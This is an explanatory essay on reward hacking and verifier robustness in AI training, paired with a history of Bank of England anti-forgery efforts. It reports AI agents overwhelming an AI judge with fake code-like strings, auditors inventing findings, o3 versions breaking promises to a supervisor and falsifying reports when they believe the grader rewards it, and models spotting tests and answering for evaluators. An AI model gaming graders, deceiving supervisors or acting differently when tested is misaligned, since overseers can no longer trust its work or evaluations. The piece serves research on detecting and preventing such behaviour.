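A second check helps most when it tests for something the known exploit cannot supply. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes using the benchmark's verifier as a training reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the verifier's AI judge, which then accepted wrong answers. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the output's style that was the same for every task.

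Rewarding style, a surface feature, usually invites gaming. Here the new check only rejected output that looked wrong, and an agent still had to pass the other checks to earn a reward. A model could probably learn to write wrong answers in an acceptable style, but it would have to find another way to get past the judge.

Two checks can also conflict, so that gaming one makes the other harder to pass. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to question other models and uncover hidden behaviors. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

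Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to game. They also found that they had to include models with nothing to hide, or the auditors would raise too many false alarms, because an auditor can do well on models with hidden behaviors by always reporting a problem. In the best configuration, half of the training used models with nothing to hide. The auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality for Claude Opus 4.6.

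### The Bank of England pays for copies

Designers can look for a shared weakness before forgers find it, as the Bank of England did two centuries ago. Adam (2023) explains in *Inimitable notes* that the Bank stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1797 and issued its first £1 and £2 notes. Many people had never handled paper money, and the quality of the notes varied. The Bank detected 3,000 forged notes in 1803 and 31,000 in 1817, according to *Printing the inimitable*, a history of the search for a better note. Between 1797 and 1817, courts sentenced more than 300 people to death for counterfeiting offenses.

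The Bank printed from copper plates that wore out quickly, so its engravers kept cutting new plates or deepening the lines on old ones. People generally agreed that genuine notes varied more than the forgeries did. Bank officials, unlike the public, could recognize real notes by "secret marks", which were accidental scratches and flaws in the engraving.

From 1817, several committees looked for a better banknote design, and craftsmen submitted notes that they hoped nobody could copy. The Bank employed engravers to try, reasoning that if they could make a good copy, so could a forger. The last firm left in the competition, Applegath & Cowper, printed complicated geometric patterns in several colors. The engravers made copies that were almost impossible to tell from the originals. The design was also so intricate that people found it hard to read.

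Adam says the Bank therefore kept its existing design but changed the paper. William Brewer, a paper maker, created a watermark of waved horizontal and vertical lines that was too complex and costly for most counterfeiters to attempt. But *Printing the inimitable* says the Bank had adopted Applegath & Cowper's proposal by 1820. Both accounts could be right if the Bank accepted the proposal, then dropped it after seeing the copies.

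The engravers were good attackers because they had the same skills as the best forgers and only had to produce a copy, not explain what was wrong with the design. Their success showed that colored patterns were easy to copy. A failure to copy the watermark would have shown much less, because their skills were in printing and making paper was a different trade. That difference also made the watermark a useful addition, since a forger who could engrave a perfect plate still needed somebody who could make the paper.

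### Attacking a verifier before training

AI developers can test a verifier in a similar way before training a model with it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and identifies three ways researchers validate them: measuring agreement with human labels, checking how well a robot performs after training with the verifier, and searching for inputs that the verifier scores wrongly. The Bank used the third method, which is the closest to what an optimizer will do.

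One such search is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for mathematics answers, code, and the commands that AI agents send to other software. Ray generated many kinds of wrong answers, such as one that mentions the right number before giving a different final answer. Ray ran each answer through both the faulty verifier and a strict one, looking for cases that only the faulty one accepted, and then added checks to the faulty verifiers one at a time.

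| Verifier | Wrong answers tested | Accepted at first | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 100 | 28, 28, 0 |
| Agent commands | 500 | 437 | 374, 187, 124, 62, 0 |
| Code | 100 | 55 | 26, 0, 0, 0 |

The second check added to the mathematics verifier looked for contradictory final answers, but it caught nothing new because the first check, which required a clearly marked final answer, had already caught those cases. By contrast, each check on agent commands caught at least 62 wrong commands that the earlier checks had missed, because it covered a different kind of fault. The number of checks would therefore have been a poor measure of the verifier's strength.

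The faulty verifiers were also easy to exploit without seeing their code. A search that tried answers from a fixed pool needed at most two attempts to find one that wrongly passed in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for agent commands, and it never needed more than four. When a simple optimizer repeatedly altered mathematics answers and kept the highest-scoring ones, their average reward reached 0.97, but only 15 percent were correct.

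Ray also tested existing tools. Math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that the strict verifier counted as wrong. The accepted answers contained the right number but did not present it as a final answer. jsonschema, a tool for checking agent commands, rejected all 80 wrong commands, but it could not read any of them, so the test did not show whether it could recognize a wrong command.

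The experiment is small, and Ray both planted the bugs and wrote the strict verifiers used to judge which answers were wrong. Even without those limits, a clean result from such a test is weak evidence. If a verifier rejects all 120 wrong answers, the true acceptance rate for answers of that kind could still be as high as 2.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a sample of 120 would miss it about 99 percent of the time, but a training run that scores 512,000 answers would produce it about 51 times, even before training made it more common.

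Other audits detect different mistakes. *Gaia2* changed correct solutions in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong, which tests for false rejections as well as false acceptances. Arunkumar and colleagues' selection error detects ranking mistakes. Zhang's audit used the untrained model's own programs, so it found weak tests that the model was already likely to exploit, while a fuzzer can find exploits that the model has never tried. None of these audits can rule out a trick that the model discovers later, so a developer may have to repeat them during training and replace the verifier.

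### Redesign and retraining

Central banks also plan to replace the security features people use to check banknotes. The US government has said it expects to redesign its notes every seven to ten years, but the gap between new versions was five years for the $20 (1998 to 2003) and seventeen for the $100 (1996 to 2013). The old notes remain legal tender, so forgers can keep copying an old design for as long as people accept it. An AI developer can stop using an old reward model completely, but the model trained with it keeps the habits it learned unless further training removes them or the developer starts again from an earlier version.

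Reward models go out of date because the model being trained begins to write answers unlike those in the original comparisons. Developers can collect new comparisons of its current answers, retrain the reward model, and continue training with the new scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies this loop, in which each model supplies part of the other's training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

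Retraining the checker on the model's output creates a further problem, because the model can influence its next checker through the answers it writes. If nearly every answer contains flattery, for example, the new comparisons provide little evidence about whether people would prefer answers without it. The paper proposes a penalty that accounts for how strongly the reward model's parameters respond to this retraining.

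Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data gives a simple way to see whether repeated retraining settles. With quality and gaming skill uncorrelated and each of variance 1, the weight that best fits people's responses to an old weight *w* is

1 / (1 + *m*²*w*²)

where *m* is how easy the feature is to manipulate. Starting from a weight of 1, the process goes as follows.

| Round of retraining | Weight when *m* = 1 | Weight when *m* = 3 |
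|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Eventually | Settles at 0.68 | Alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 |

When the feature is easy to manipulate, the designer keeps overreacting. A high weight leads to so much gaming that the feature looks almost useless, so the designer cuts the weight. People then stop gaming, the feature looks reliable again, and the designer raises the weight. In this model, the weights settle if *m* is below 2 and cycle if it is above 2.

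With *m* = 3, cycling raises the average squared error to about 5.2 in the rounds with the high weight and 0.8 in the others, compared with 0.6 at the weight where the process could have settled and 1 if the designer ignored the feature. Moving only halfway to the newly fitted weight each time stops the cycling, and the weight gets close to 0.40 within three rounds. Keeping older comparisons in a reward model's training data may help for the same reason. For a language model, a weaker KL penalty makes features easier to manipulate, so it also makes cycling more likely.

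Perdomo and colleagues proved in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model's predictions, and can fail to settle if they respond strongly. Large language models do not meet those conditions, so the proof does not guarantee that retraining a reward model will settle. Even if it does settle, the resulting reward model can still make exploitable mistakes.

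### Learning what any grader wants

The main objection to using many different checks is that they may teach a model to work out what each grader rewards. A trick that exploits one verifier is useless with the next, but the habit of working out what will score highly can help with all of them. Researchers call this habit *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeker may do excellent work when it predicts that the grader will reward it.

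Training can strengthen such a habit even if no checker looks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits spread through a population. If training strengthens each answer in proportion to its reward, the average level of a trait changes by

(covariance of the trait and the reward) / (average reward)

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10 percent of its attempts, and succeeds 60 percent of the time when it does and 50 percent when it doesn't. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so one round raises the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader from 10 to 11.8 percent. If the advantage stays the same, that share reaches about 81 percent after 20 rounds. In the paper's simulation, a trait that did not count toward the reward became more common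 when it was correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative.

A forum post, *Physics of RL*, explains why variety might matter. Its model divides attempts into those that reason about the reward and those that use a *local skill*, which works in one training environment and transfers poorly to others. If a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training and splits them evenly among 100 environments, each local skill gets only 10 rounds of practice, instead of the 1,000 it would get if there were only one environment. A habit that transfers perfectly still benefits from all 1,000.

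In the post's simulations, reward-seeking took over once the training was varied enough, and the rarer it was at the start, the more variety this took. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage from the start and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favor any skill that works across many tasks, including the honest skills that developers want.

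*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a more general account of how training pressures make traits more or less common. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The paper's tests on real language models in several training setups support the framework as a way to describe how traits spread, but they don't establish that varied graders turned any leading model into a reward-seeker.

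The best evidence that reward-seeking can grow in a real training run comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to measure, because a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' wishes behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

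1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents saying that the grader preferred one thing and the developer's leadership, or users, preferred the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

The documents had to describe two opposing preferences. In early tests, models that read only about one party's preference often assumed that others shared it.

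Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
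|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. It already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

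The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their choices in conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

To validate the method, they trained models to please a known party. The method generally identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

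This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number or kind of graders, so it doesn't show that the variety of graders caused the increase. The effect also may not generalize to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result.

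Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers it far from certain that models will develop such motives. It points to *inoculation prompting*, which tells a model during training that it is allowed to exploit the grader in that setting. A model that just follows instructions can then get as much reward as a reward-seeker.

The objection also applies less to some combinations of checks than to others. The toy model's argument is about training in many different environments, and it seems most relevant when different tasks have graders with different preferences. It seems less relevant when a developer averages the same five reward models on every task, which is in effect a single grader. Using one flawed grader everywhere still wouldn't avoid the problem, because the model being trained could learn to exploit that grader's mistakes directly.

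If a model does become a reward-seeker, though, testing it with a new verifier may not reveal this, because the model will also try to work out what the new verifier rewards. Højmark and colleagues could detect reward-seeking because they changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preference without stating that preference in the prompt. When prompts did state it, some models recognized the test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.
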